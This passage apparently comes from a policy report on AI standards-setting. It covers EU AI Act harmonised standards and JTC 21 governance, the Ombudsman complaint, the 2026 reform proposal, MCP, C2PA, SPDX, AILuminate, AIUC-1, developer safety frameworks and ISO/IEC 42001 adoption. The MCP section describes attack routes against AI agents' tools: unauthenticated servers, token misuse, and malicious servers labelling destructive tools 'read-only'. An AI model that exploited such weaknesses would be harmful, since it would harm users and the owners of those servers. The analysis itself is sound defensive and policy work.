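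CEN and CENELEC also call EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, but a published standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. In February 2026, five months before EN 18286 was published, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not yet cited any AI Act standard there. A company can check for a citation by looking for the standard's number in the Official Journal, since an announcement may call a standard "harmonised" before it has been cited.

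EN 18286 and the related drafts cover high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

### Postponing the law

Because no standards were ready, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The duties for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as toys and lifts, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

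Under the original proposal, the duties for listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that enough standards or other help existed, and no later than December 2027. This would have protected companies from complying without guidance, but it would also have rewarded them for obstructing the standards. A company expecting compliance to cost €100,000 a month would have saved that amount for every month that JTC 21 fell further behind, up to €1.6 million over the 16 months of possible delay.

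Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, which removed most of this incentive. Some remains, because companies may expect another long delay to lead to another postponement. There is no public evidence that any company deliberately slowed JTC 21.

The postponement mainly helps small providers. A large developer can pay lawyers and engineers to show compliance without a standard, but a company with 20 employees may not be able to. The postponement also makes job applicants, and others whom the systems are used to make decisions about, wait another 16 months for the Act's high-risk protections.

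Under the AI Act, the Commission can write common specifications, which are its own technical requirements, when harmonised standards are late or inadequate. It could therefore have acted as the outside tie-breaker in Farrell and Simcoe's models. But in February 2026, while most of the standards were still unfinished, it said that it wasn't planning to write any common specifications, which weakened the threat that it would step in. It added that it might publish guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

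### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 has participants from more than 20 countries, but no official public record shows whom they work for. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that even its own staff could not see the experts' other affiliations on the platform.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. In March 2025 a task group within JTC 21 sent the experts a questionnaire about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

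Both counts could be right, because they use different categories. Suppose that 38 of 100 experts work for companies, 17 are consultants and 45 work for universities, charities or public bodies. If the consultants count as business, 55% of the experts represent business. If all the consultants describe themselves as independent, 62% of the experts count as coming from outside industry.

The survey also probably overrepresents people who care about inclusiveness, since they had more reason to respond. The Commission's summary gives no response rate. An outside count can include only the people researchers manage to identify, and employees who mention the committee in public may not be typical members.

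Knowing who pays for each expert's time would be more useful. A consultant may advise both an AI developer and a consumer group, and neither "business" nor "independent" describes that well. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for consultants to disclose their clients. Counting experts by employer can also make a multinational's presence hard to judge, because its subsidiaries can seek seats through several national bodies.

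Public money makes up for some of the imbalance. The EU gives an average of €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards (SBS), €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). These grants have to cover all of the organisations' work on standards, of which AI is a small part. ETUC's grant would pay for only a handful of full-time specialists.

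The Commission argues that companies should have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. That is a good reason to include them, but not a basis for deciding how many of the seats they should have. The standards will also affect job applicants and patients, and very few of them can spend years in committee meetings.

### Attendance and influence

Neither count shows who changed the text, because an expert can attend every meeting without persuading anyone. As at ISO, companies have no vote of their own.

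Some positions in JTC 21 carry more influence than an ordinary seat. SBS provides the convenor of the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, three of the most important subjects. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ECOS appears to follow the work without taking much part in technical discussions. These positions show that large companies don't run all of JTC 21's work. However, a convenor is supposed to be neutral, so SBS's role is not evidence that small companies got the text they wanted.

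The Commission has the best-documented influence on the European standards. Its decision that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable led to a separate European standard. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They have no vote and do not write the drafts, but they explain what the Act requires, and the Commission later decides whether to cite the finished standard, so drafters have good reason to listen to them. This influence could protect the public from a weak standard, or it could discourage experts from proposing something stricter than the officials had in mind.

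There is no comparable public evidence that large AI companies weakened a particular clause, and no good evidence that they didn't. To find out, researchers would need the successive drafts, the comments on each, the names of the commenters' employers and the committee's responses.

Researchers could use those records to repeat Sidak's comparison of accepted and rejected comments at IEEE. Suppose JTC 21 accepted 100 of 200 comments from large developers (50%) and 15 of 50 from charities (30%). That gap would be a reason to look further, but many of the developers' comments might be simple corrections that nobody opposed. Researchers would have to compare only the comments that proposed making a requirement stricter or looser, then check whether the accepted changes survived into the final text.

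### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should be able to find out who writes them. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents published, under rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

The two sides had already disagreed about how open the committee was. The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency was part of the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, which meeting leaders mention at the start of every meeting. But the same code restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and employer without consent. The European Ombudsman also noted the Commission's explanation that minutes and participant lists circulate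 inside the committee, and that data protection and copyright prevent the minutes from being published.

The Commission made two main arguments against the complaint. The first was that the 2024 ruling on free access applies only to standards cited in the Official Journal, and not to drafts, minutes and comments, which have no legal effect. The second was that it had to refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

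It argued on practical grounds that rules for expert groups would not suit a standards committee. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, so the rules would exclude AI developers and the committee would lose their expertise. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but it doesn't answer the request to publish affiliations, because a developer's employee can name their employer and stay on the committee. ASME made its volunteers sign conflict-of-interest statements after the Hydrolevel case and continued to use industry experts.

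In an April 2026 letter to the Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards. The Court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in releasing minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later had a firmer headline, *Commission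 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and the office has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. But the Commission has some power over them, because it writes the requests for standards and provides part of their funding. In its AI request, it already requires them to report every six months, including on how they helped small companies and civil society take part. In the next request, it could also ask for the number of experts by type of employer, without naming anyone. That would settle the argument about the two counts and avoid most of the concern about personal data.

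### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation for the whole European standards system. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the main changes:

- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests.
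- It would use common specifications as a fallback, under clearer rules.
- Companies could use interim documents to help show conformity while the full standard was still in progress.
- Other standards organisations could contribute when the work was urgent or highly specialised, and the Commission could make more use of specifications from outside the European system.
- European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities, and to be transparent.
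- People would get free access to standards developed under EU law through dedicated repositories, in line with the recent court rulings.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that the Commission wants to set up an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to coordinate strategy.

Deadlines alone may not achieve much, since CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and the Commission then set another. The rules on common specifications are probably the more important change, because they determine when the Commission can set specifications itself.

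Industry groups dislike common specifications. The *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications*, which responded to an earlier plan to extend their use to more laws, warns that they would create a parallel structure and undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry. That is a fair concern if the Commission uses them often, since companies have less reason to send experts to a committee that the Commission may overrule. But the signatories also benefit from a system in which industry writes most of the technical rules. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), raises the more practical and still unsettled question of who would hold the copyright if the Commission reused text from existing standards.

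Bringing in other organisations could help with AI, because much of the expertise in testing software lies outside CEN and CENELEC. Adach (2026) expects open-source communities to benefit significantly (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software). Having more organisations to choose from could also encourage forum shopping. In Lerner and Tirole's model, companies that choose a lenient body lose users' trust. That loss would matter less here, because a presumption of conformity would have the same legal value whichever organisation had done the technical work. The Commission's review would be the only obstacle to companies that favoured a lenient organisation.

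Interim documents would be useful in a field that changes as fast as AI, particularly for test methods. But a company that already complied with a lenient interim document would lose interest in finishing a stricter standard. The EU could prevent this by giving each interim document an expiry date, as ISO and IEC do with their Publicly Available Specifications, although their six-year limit would be far too long for an AI test.

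Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC support the proposed reform's aim of faster standards but think parts of it would fragment and weaken the system. They have a commercial interest in this argument, since the proposal would give some of their work to other organisations.

The proposal promises small companies more influence, but their associations are not satisfied. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from the small-business association SMEunited, warns that the reform could reduce small companies' role to supporting EU legislation, although they also need standards for ordinary business reasons. In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomed the reform's objectives but called for stronger representation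 of small firms.

### How much consensus to give up for speed

Four years is still slow for AI. On that schedule, a standard requested in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, would arrive in May 2027. That would leave seven months for the Commission to review and cite it, and for companies to apply it, before the duties began in December.

Some measures can save time with very little loss of consensus. The Commission already gives CEN and CENELEC grants that can pay for secretariat staff and outside experts. Professional editors and training would help a committee full of newcomers without silencing anybody. CEN and CENELEC have also shortened some administrative steps. These measures would not settle a real conflict of interests, but extra staff can solve the problems of inexperience and unclear drafts.

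Skipping a response to comments does more harm, because public enquiry is where outsiders have the best chance of changing a standard. A charity that could not afford two years of meetings may still be able to read one draft and send ten pages of criticism. If JTC 21 leaves that criticism for a later version, the charity will have taken part without affecting the first version. Companies will already have built their compliance systems around that version, and will have a reason to oppose expensive corrections.

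Delay also excludes charities and small companies. Until there is a standard, large providers can rely on their own lawyers' reading of the Act, and what those providers do may become accepted practice before smaller organisations have any say. An imperfect standard that JTC 21 corrects within a year could be better than a carefully negotiated one that arrives three years later.

As a compromise, JTC 21 could postpone only the comments that can safely wait. It could publish an unclear definition and improve it later, but hold back a test if several national bodies had shown that unsafe systems can pass it. Companies with a stake in the test should not decide alone which comments can wait. Commission staff could decide, since they review the standard anyway, provided they published their reasons.

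Parliament and the national governments still have to agree on the reform, and can change it. The reform will probably come too late for the first AI Act standards, which CEN and CENELEC planned to have available by the end of 2026, but it could govern their revisions.

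## AI standards written by companies, consortia and foundations

CEN and CENELEC took 38 months to publish EN 18286 after the Commission's first request. Anthropic wrote the first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 without a standards committee. MCP went through five versions in 20 months, and by then it was the usual way to connect AI models to outside tools and data.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reports that firms are unsure which ones to follow. The four standards below all come from outside the formal standards bodies.

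| | Started by | Who decides on the text | Terms of use | Certificate or mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic, 2024 | Core maintainers vote, and two lead maintainers can veto | Free under an open-source licence | None needed; conformance tests for developer kits |
| C2PA | Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others, 2021 | A steering committee of member organisations | Free text; members license essential patents without royalties | Conformance programme and a "CR" icon |
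| AILuminate | MLCommons, 2024 | MLCommons, through a working group | Sample questions free, official questions secret | Published grades |
| AIUC-1 | The insurance start-up AIUC, 2025 | The company | Free to read, owned by the company | Paid certificate after an audit |

### Who controls the Model Context Protocol

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the AAIF as a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software. According to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2025), the AAIF's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction.

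The Stack reports that eight "platinum" members, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 and got a board seat. Gold members pay $200,000 each and share one seat. At those prices, the first 18 gold members paid a total of $3.6 million for one seat, while the platinum members paid $2.8 million for eight. Each platinum member also has a representative on the technical committee, which reviews new projects, according to the board's chair in Nalley (2026), *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, according to AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Surpasses 300 Members in Less Than One Year* (2026).

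None of this money buys a vote on Model Context Protocol, whose governance rules reserve no seats for companies. Anyone can propose a change, and the core maintainers, who serve as individuals, meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. The two lead maintainers, who hold the role for life, can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers.

Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) work for Anthropic. Den Delimarsky joined David Soria Parra in the role in April 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, so the other maintainers can't vote to abolish the lead maintainers' veto. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member could steer things alone. That may be true of the foundation's budget, but two employees of one member can block any change to MCP.

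Anthropic still has reason to be careful with this power. The core maintainers include people from OpenAI and Amazon, and MCP would be worth much less to Anthropic if their companies left. Those companies could develop their own version, because the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy and modify the specification. But the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, so they would need a new name for it, and they would have to persuade thousands of developers to switch.

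Apache 2.0's patent licence covers only what each contributor supplied, whereas the W3C's royalty-free policy also binds companies that join a working group but contribute nothing.

MCP has spread very quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the kits developers use to build with MCP. Downloads exaggerate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. Support for the protocol in competing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot is better evidence of adoption.

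### Security rules that came after adoption

An MCP server is a program that gives an AI model tools, such as tools for searching a company's files or sending email. Early servers mostly ran on the user's own computer, where a login mattered less. On the open internet, anyone who finds a server without a login can use its tools.

| Version | Main security change |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No compulsory authentication |
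| March 2025 | First rules on authorisation; labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it |
| June 2025 | Access tokens tied to a particular server; a page of security advice |
| November 2025 | A new preferred way for unfamiliar apps to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Six more changes to authorisation |

The authorisation rules use OAuth, which lets one app use a person's account on another service. The person approves the request, and the app gets a token that works like a temporary key. A malicious server that received a token might try to use it somewhere else. In the June 2025 version, Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore required apps to name the server they wanted a token for, and servers to refuse tokens meant for a different one.

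One of the July 2026 changes deals with a related trick, in which an attacker confuses an app about which service has answered its login request. The app must now record which service it expects, compare that with the name in the reply, and stop if the two differ. However, the rules only recommend that login services include their name. If a service omits its name and never said it would include it, the app continues without the check. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a future version will require apps to reject such replies. A gradual change is reasonable because many login services belong to companies that have no part in writing MCP, but until then some replies can go unchecked.

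Authorisation is still optional for server owners, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets detailed rules for servers that use it.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. About 41% had no authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% relied on fixed keys or passwords. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one let anybody search more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

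Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each one implemented it, 325 flaws in total. These were only about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey, the ones that outsiders could register with and test. The researchers had to leave out 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well be safer.

A later audit, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested 414 servers in July 2026 and reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%, which includes servers that use fixed keys. The two studies found their servers in different ways, and Padilla's tests probably missed many well-protected ones, so the difference doesn't show that security declined. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers in one round had disappeared three days later. Many of these were probably experiments, so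 counting servers overstates the danger to real users.

### What compatibility can enforce

A protocol can enforce a safety rule if products that ignore the rule can't connect. Since July 2026, for example, each request has to state its purpose in a header, and servers must reject a request whose header doesn't match its contents. A company's security filter can therefore block dangerous operations by reading only the header.

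Compliance with other rules can't be checked from the messages alone. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) requires apps to get the user's consent before running any tool, but acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An app that never asks for consent can send exactly the same request as one that does. The labels for harmless tools are also unreliable, because a malicious server can put a "read-only" label on a tool that deletes files.

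A login falls between these two cases. The protocol could require one for every connection but doesn't, so a server without a login works with every app and is easier to set up. The owner's decision is therefore a safety game, even though the protocol is a compatibility standard, and network effects don't change the owner's choice.

The companies that make the main AI apps could get more server owners to add proper authorisation. Anthropic's directory for Claude listed more than 950 MCP servers in July 2026. If Anthropic and OpenAI blocked Claude and ChatGPT from connecting to servers that offered private data without proper authorisation, most owners would probably add it within weeks. A rule for all servers would be too broad, since a server that gives out weather forecasts needs no login. It would also give a few large AI developers more control over whose tools can reach customers.

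Such a rule would have been easier to introduce in 2024, when there was almost no existing software for it to break. By December 2025 there were about 10,000 active servers. The maintainers did accept breaking changes in July 2026, but mainly so that MCP could run more easily across many machines. That redesign also has security drawbacks. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reports that it moves critical responsibilities from the protocol to developers and operators. For example, a server can now give the AI model an identifier for a shopping basket and expect it back later. If the server doesn't check whose basket it is, anyone who obtains the identifier may be able to use the basket. The security company Akamai reached a mixed verdict, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026).

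In January 2026 CoSAI, an industry coalition hosted by OASIS, approved a separate security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), but nobody has to follow it to connect through MCP. A new rule for MCP's maintainers may achieve more. Under this rule, a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the project has a test for it, and the project uses the same tests to score the official developer kits. If the kits are secure by default, developers who never read the specification will still get much of the benefit.

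### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes a standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. A camera or program attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and editing software can add what it changed. Other software can then detect whether somebody has altered the file or the record since the last signature. The record doesn't prove that a picture shows a real event, since a photographer can stage a scene, and a file without a record may be genuine.

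Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, Arm and the image-verification company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Leica, Nikon and Sony have built the C2PA standard into cameras. Google has built it into its Pixel 10 phone, and OpenAI has built it into its image and video generators.

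These records are of little use if viewers never see them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video carrying C2PA's record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it wasn't real. A social network still works if it strips out the record, so it has little to lose. A company's membership of the steering committee is therefore poor evidence that even its own products have adopted the standard.

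C2PA's text is free, but a signature is useful only if the software checking it trusts the signer. The coalition keeps a list of trusted certificate issuers, and a product has to pass its conformance programme to get a certificate from one of them. Control of that list probably matters more than control of the text. Certificates also allow quick corrections, because they can be revoked without revising the standard. In September 2025, a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for that model.

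### A bill of materials designed for adoption

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. The SPDX project, part of the Linux Foundation, has extended its standard for these lists to cover AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025), written by people who took part in the work, gives an unusually detailed account of it.

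The working group started in 2021 and held weekly online meetings that anyone could join. By May 2024 it had met 82 times. It decided by consensus and, from April 2022, published recordings of its meetings. Volunteers came and went as their employers' priorities changed, which sometimes left important work unfinished. The group therefore gave a rotating core of members the authority to make decisions.

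Members considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. A field had to be relevant, there had to be a way to represent it, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. These criteria helped settle arguments with people who wanted to add or remove a field for vague reasons. Only five of the model fields and six of the dataset fields are compulsory.

Early drafts had asked for much more, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed records. A complete list for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes. Rajbahadur and colleagues also note that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, lack a complete model card, the information sheet that developers publish with a model. The group concluded that it should put adoption ahead of completeness.

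That approach has a drawback for safety. The group chose compulsory fields partly because companies were likely to have the information already, so filling them in may change very little. It also replaced a long list of possible biases with one field for known bias. A developer that tests carefully may have to admit to several problems there, and can end up looking worse than one that never tests for bias and has nothing to report.

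Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the fields could hold 13 of the 14 kinds of information they examined from the AI Act's registration rules, all except who took part in the testing. The fields also covered everything on a large software company's internal ethics and legal checklists. These checks are useful for judging whether the format can hold the information, but they don't show how many companies use it. The people who reported them also helped write the format.

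The project also shows that an open group can fall behind the technology. SPDX released the new fields in April 2024, when developers were already building products on large general-purpose models. The group is now preparing fields for prompts, agents and fine-tuned versions. SPDX also plans to submit the specification to ISO.

### A safety test with secret questions

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how often a chatbot gives an unsafe answer in twelve areas, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Its working group included engineers from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as academics and civil society representatives.

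The benchmark has 24,000 questions. Half are for practice, and half are kept secret so that they don't end up in training data. Other AI models judge the responses. The system being tested gets one of five grades, mostly by comparison with a reference built from openly available models. "Good" means it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as the reference, and "excellent" means fewer than one answer in a thousand is unsafe.

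Suppose the reference gives 120 unsafe answers to the 12,000 secret questions. A chatbot that gave 150 would be graded "good", one that gave 50 "very good", and one that gave fewer than 12 "excellent". None of the systems in the first results reached the top grade. Comparing systems with a reference makes the grades achievable, but customers could easily take "good" to mean safe enough, when it means about as safe as some other models were in 2024.

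Keeping the questions secret avoids one problem, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair or whether the judging models make mistakes. MLCommons publishes sample questions and its grading method, which helps. Confidential inspection would help more, as long as some inspectors came from outside the consortium, whose members include companies that build chatbots.

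### A standard owned by an insurance company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. To be certified, a company pays for an audit by an approved firm and for technical tests, which AIUC requires at least every three months. The certificate lasts a year and can help the company get insurance against harm caused by its agents. Early customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

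AIUC says it updates AIUC-1 every quarter with advice from outside experts. The experts have no binding vote, and the company can change the text when it likes. This makes AIUC-1 one of the fastest standards to revise. Frequent testing should also make it harder to pass with paperwork alone.

As with boiler inspections, the link to insurance makes the test more trustworthy only if whoever sets the test also bears a large part of the losses. If AIUC earned a commission on each policy while another insurer paid the claims, AIUC would profit from certifying even risky customers. Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore ask who pays when a certified agent causes harm. Published figures on claims from certified and uncertified agents would be more useful, but the market is too young to have many.

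### The developers' own safety frameworks

Leading AI developers have also written rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the protections the company intends to use if a model has these abilities. Other developers have copied this structure, and some laws now require such a document, so the frameworks have become de facto standards.

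Safety frameworks written by AI companies cost nothing to read or copy, and the people who write them have access to the most advanced models. Companies can also change them quickly. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, sixteen months after the first. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and extended some safety reviews to models that the company uses only internally. Both changes made the framework stricter, and the company could make them without waiting for a committee.

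By contrast, Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the company's promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its protections were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Although the commitment is weaker, the new version gives outsiders more information by promising regular public reports on risk.

Anthropic's reasoning is what the safety game predicts. OpenAI had already put the same reasoning into its framework in April 2025, in a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after confirming that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. If every developer had such a clause, however, one company's release of a a high-risk system without those safeguards could give all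 the others a reason to loosen their requirements.

The Frontier Model Forum could in theory help the developers keep to their standards together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes reports on testing and risk management, and in March 2025 its members announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The Forum is a good place to compare methods, since few other people have experience running these tests. But its members fund and govern it, it issues no certificates, and the public has no vote. Developers outside the Forum can ignore its advice without penalty.

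### Speed against outside votes

The argument for leaving a standard to its authors is strongest when the question is technical and mistakes are easy to see. If an MCP login check has a security flaw, its authors can probably fix it faster than a committee of national delegates. Users will notice if the fix breaks their software, and competitors can read the change before it takes effect.

When a standard sets how much risk to accept, an outside vote would add legitimacy that the standard's author can't supply, however well informed. A company's engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide what chance is acceptable to everyone else. Their employer also gains from a lenient answer.

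Outsiders can be free to join a standards group and still have little influence over it. The bill-of-materials group had 92 participants, but only 20 of them came to more than six of its 82 meetings. People who miss the discussion gain little from a vote at the end. Opening the vote to outsiders can also give votes to the wrong people, as happened with the steel companies at NFPA.

The more serious objection is that developers may promise less if they can't take a promise back. If Anthropic had needed outsiders' permission to drop its commitment on training, it might never have made the commitment. That would have been a loss if the commitment made the company more careful for two and a half years, but a smaller one if the company was always going to drop it when it became hard to keep.

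AI developers would more readily accept a requirement to give notice before dropping a safeguard than an outside veto over the decision. MCP's maintainers now have to wait at least twelve months between marking a feature for removal and removing it, so that developers who use MCP have time to adapt their products. AI developers could give the public similar notice, and could still add safeguards without waiting.

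## How widely AI safety standards are adopted and what adoption changes

A company that says it has adopted an AI standard may have passed an outside audit, or its managers may only have used the document for ideas. Surveys and press releases often treat the two alike. Neither kind of adoption shows that the company's AI systems do less harm. The best evidence on whether adoption reduces harm comes from other industries.

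### Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001

An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, such as assigning roles and assessing an AI system's impact. A company must justify any it leaves out. Certification is voluntary. A private firm audits the company, and the certificate typically lasts three years, with a follow-up audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

ISO keeps no official count of these certificates, so the last row of the table is much less reliable than the others.

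| Standard | Subject | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality management | 1,474,118 |
| ISO 14001 | Environmental management | 676,232 |
| ISO 45001 | Safety at work | 542,527 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information security | 96,709 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management | About 350 organisations |

The figures for the older standards come from Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which doesn't list ISO/IEC 42001. The estimate of 350 for mid-2026 comes from NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026). NovelVista sells ISO/IEC 42001 training and credits the number only to unnamed "industry compilations". According to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*, the consultancy BCG said in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations certified. Both claims could be true if certification is growing quickly, or if BCG was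 certified long before it said so.

A better count would be difficult to make. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) reports that the international database of certificates doesn't let users list those issued by a particular firm. Nine months after the certification firm BSI announced that the British accreditation body had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001, the body's public register did not mention the standard. Tesseract Academy sells checks on suppliers' claims, so it benefits if buyers think such claims are hard to verify, but it has published its code and anyone can repeat the search.

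Early certificates also rest on weaker checks. Firms sold them for about 19 months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for judging certifiers' competence. Until then, accreditation bodies used more general rules. Early certificates can still be useful, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't easily tell which rules applied.

Few organizations hold a certificate, but they include some of the most important companies. CEPA, a think tank, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. But a large company's certificate may cover only part of its work. AWS obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four named services, and passed the first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. Customers can learn little from that result about AWS's other services.

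### Surveys of the NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is free and has no official certificate, so researchers can measure its use only by asking companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 2025 figures from a survey that Stanford University ran with the consultancy McKinsey. In that survey, 33% of organisations said the framework influenced their decisions on responsible AI, and 36% said the same of ISO/IEC 42001. The respondents were business leaders from several regions, but not from China.

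Citing a standard as an influence is a much looser test of adoption than certification. At the survey's rate, 360 of every 1,000 similar companies would cite ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence, about as many as seem to hold a certificate worldwide. A manager may name a standard because a customer asked about it or a consultant used it to draw up a checklist.

In another survey, by the insurance broker Gallagher, 43% of more than 1,200 businesses had no formal framework for managing AI risks, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026). This suggests an upper limit of 57% for serious use of AI safety standards, since that share covers frameworks of any kind, whether NIST's, ISO's or the businesses' own.

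NIST also publishes a free table that matches its framework to ISO/IEC 42001, which could help a company move from one to the other. Tesseract Academy found that the table's 281 references point to the standard's main clauses and to the guidance on its controls, but none points to the 38 controls themselves, which certification auditors examine. The guidance and the controls have matching numbers, so it is usually simple to find the right control, but a small company has to buy the standard to be sure.

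### Laws that refer to standards

Governments can increase adoption of a standard without making it compulsory. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to TechInformed, companies that don't sign must show another way that they meet their obligations.

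About 26 companies initially signed the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Euronews, 2025). Meta refused, saying the code restricted innovation. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the other chapters for "overreach". The early list included no companies based in China.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of the code's effect on safety. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, so a small developer can sign the whole code without having to do anything under that chapter. A later list from the European Commission names 21 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone, and only a handful of them build models near the frontier. The refusals are more informative. xAI accepted the safety chapter, so safety duties were evidently not its main objection. The Commission says Meta later signed a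 separate EU code on marking AI-generated content, so Meta doesn't reject all such codes.

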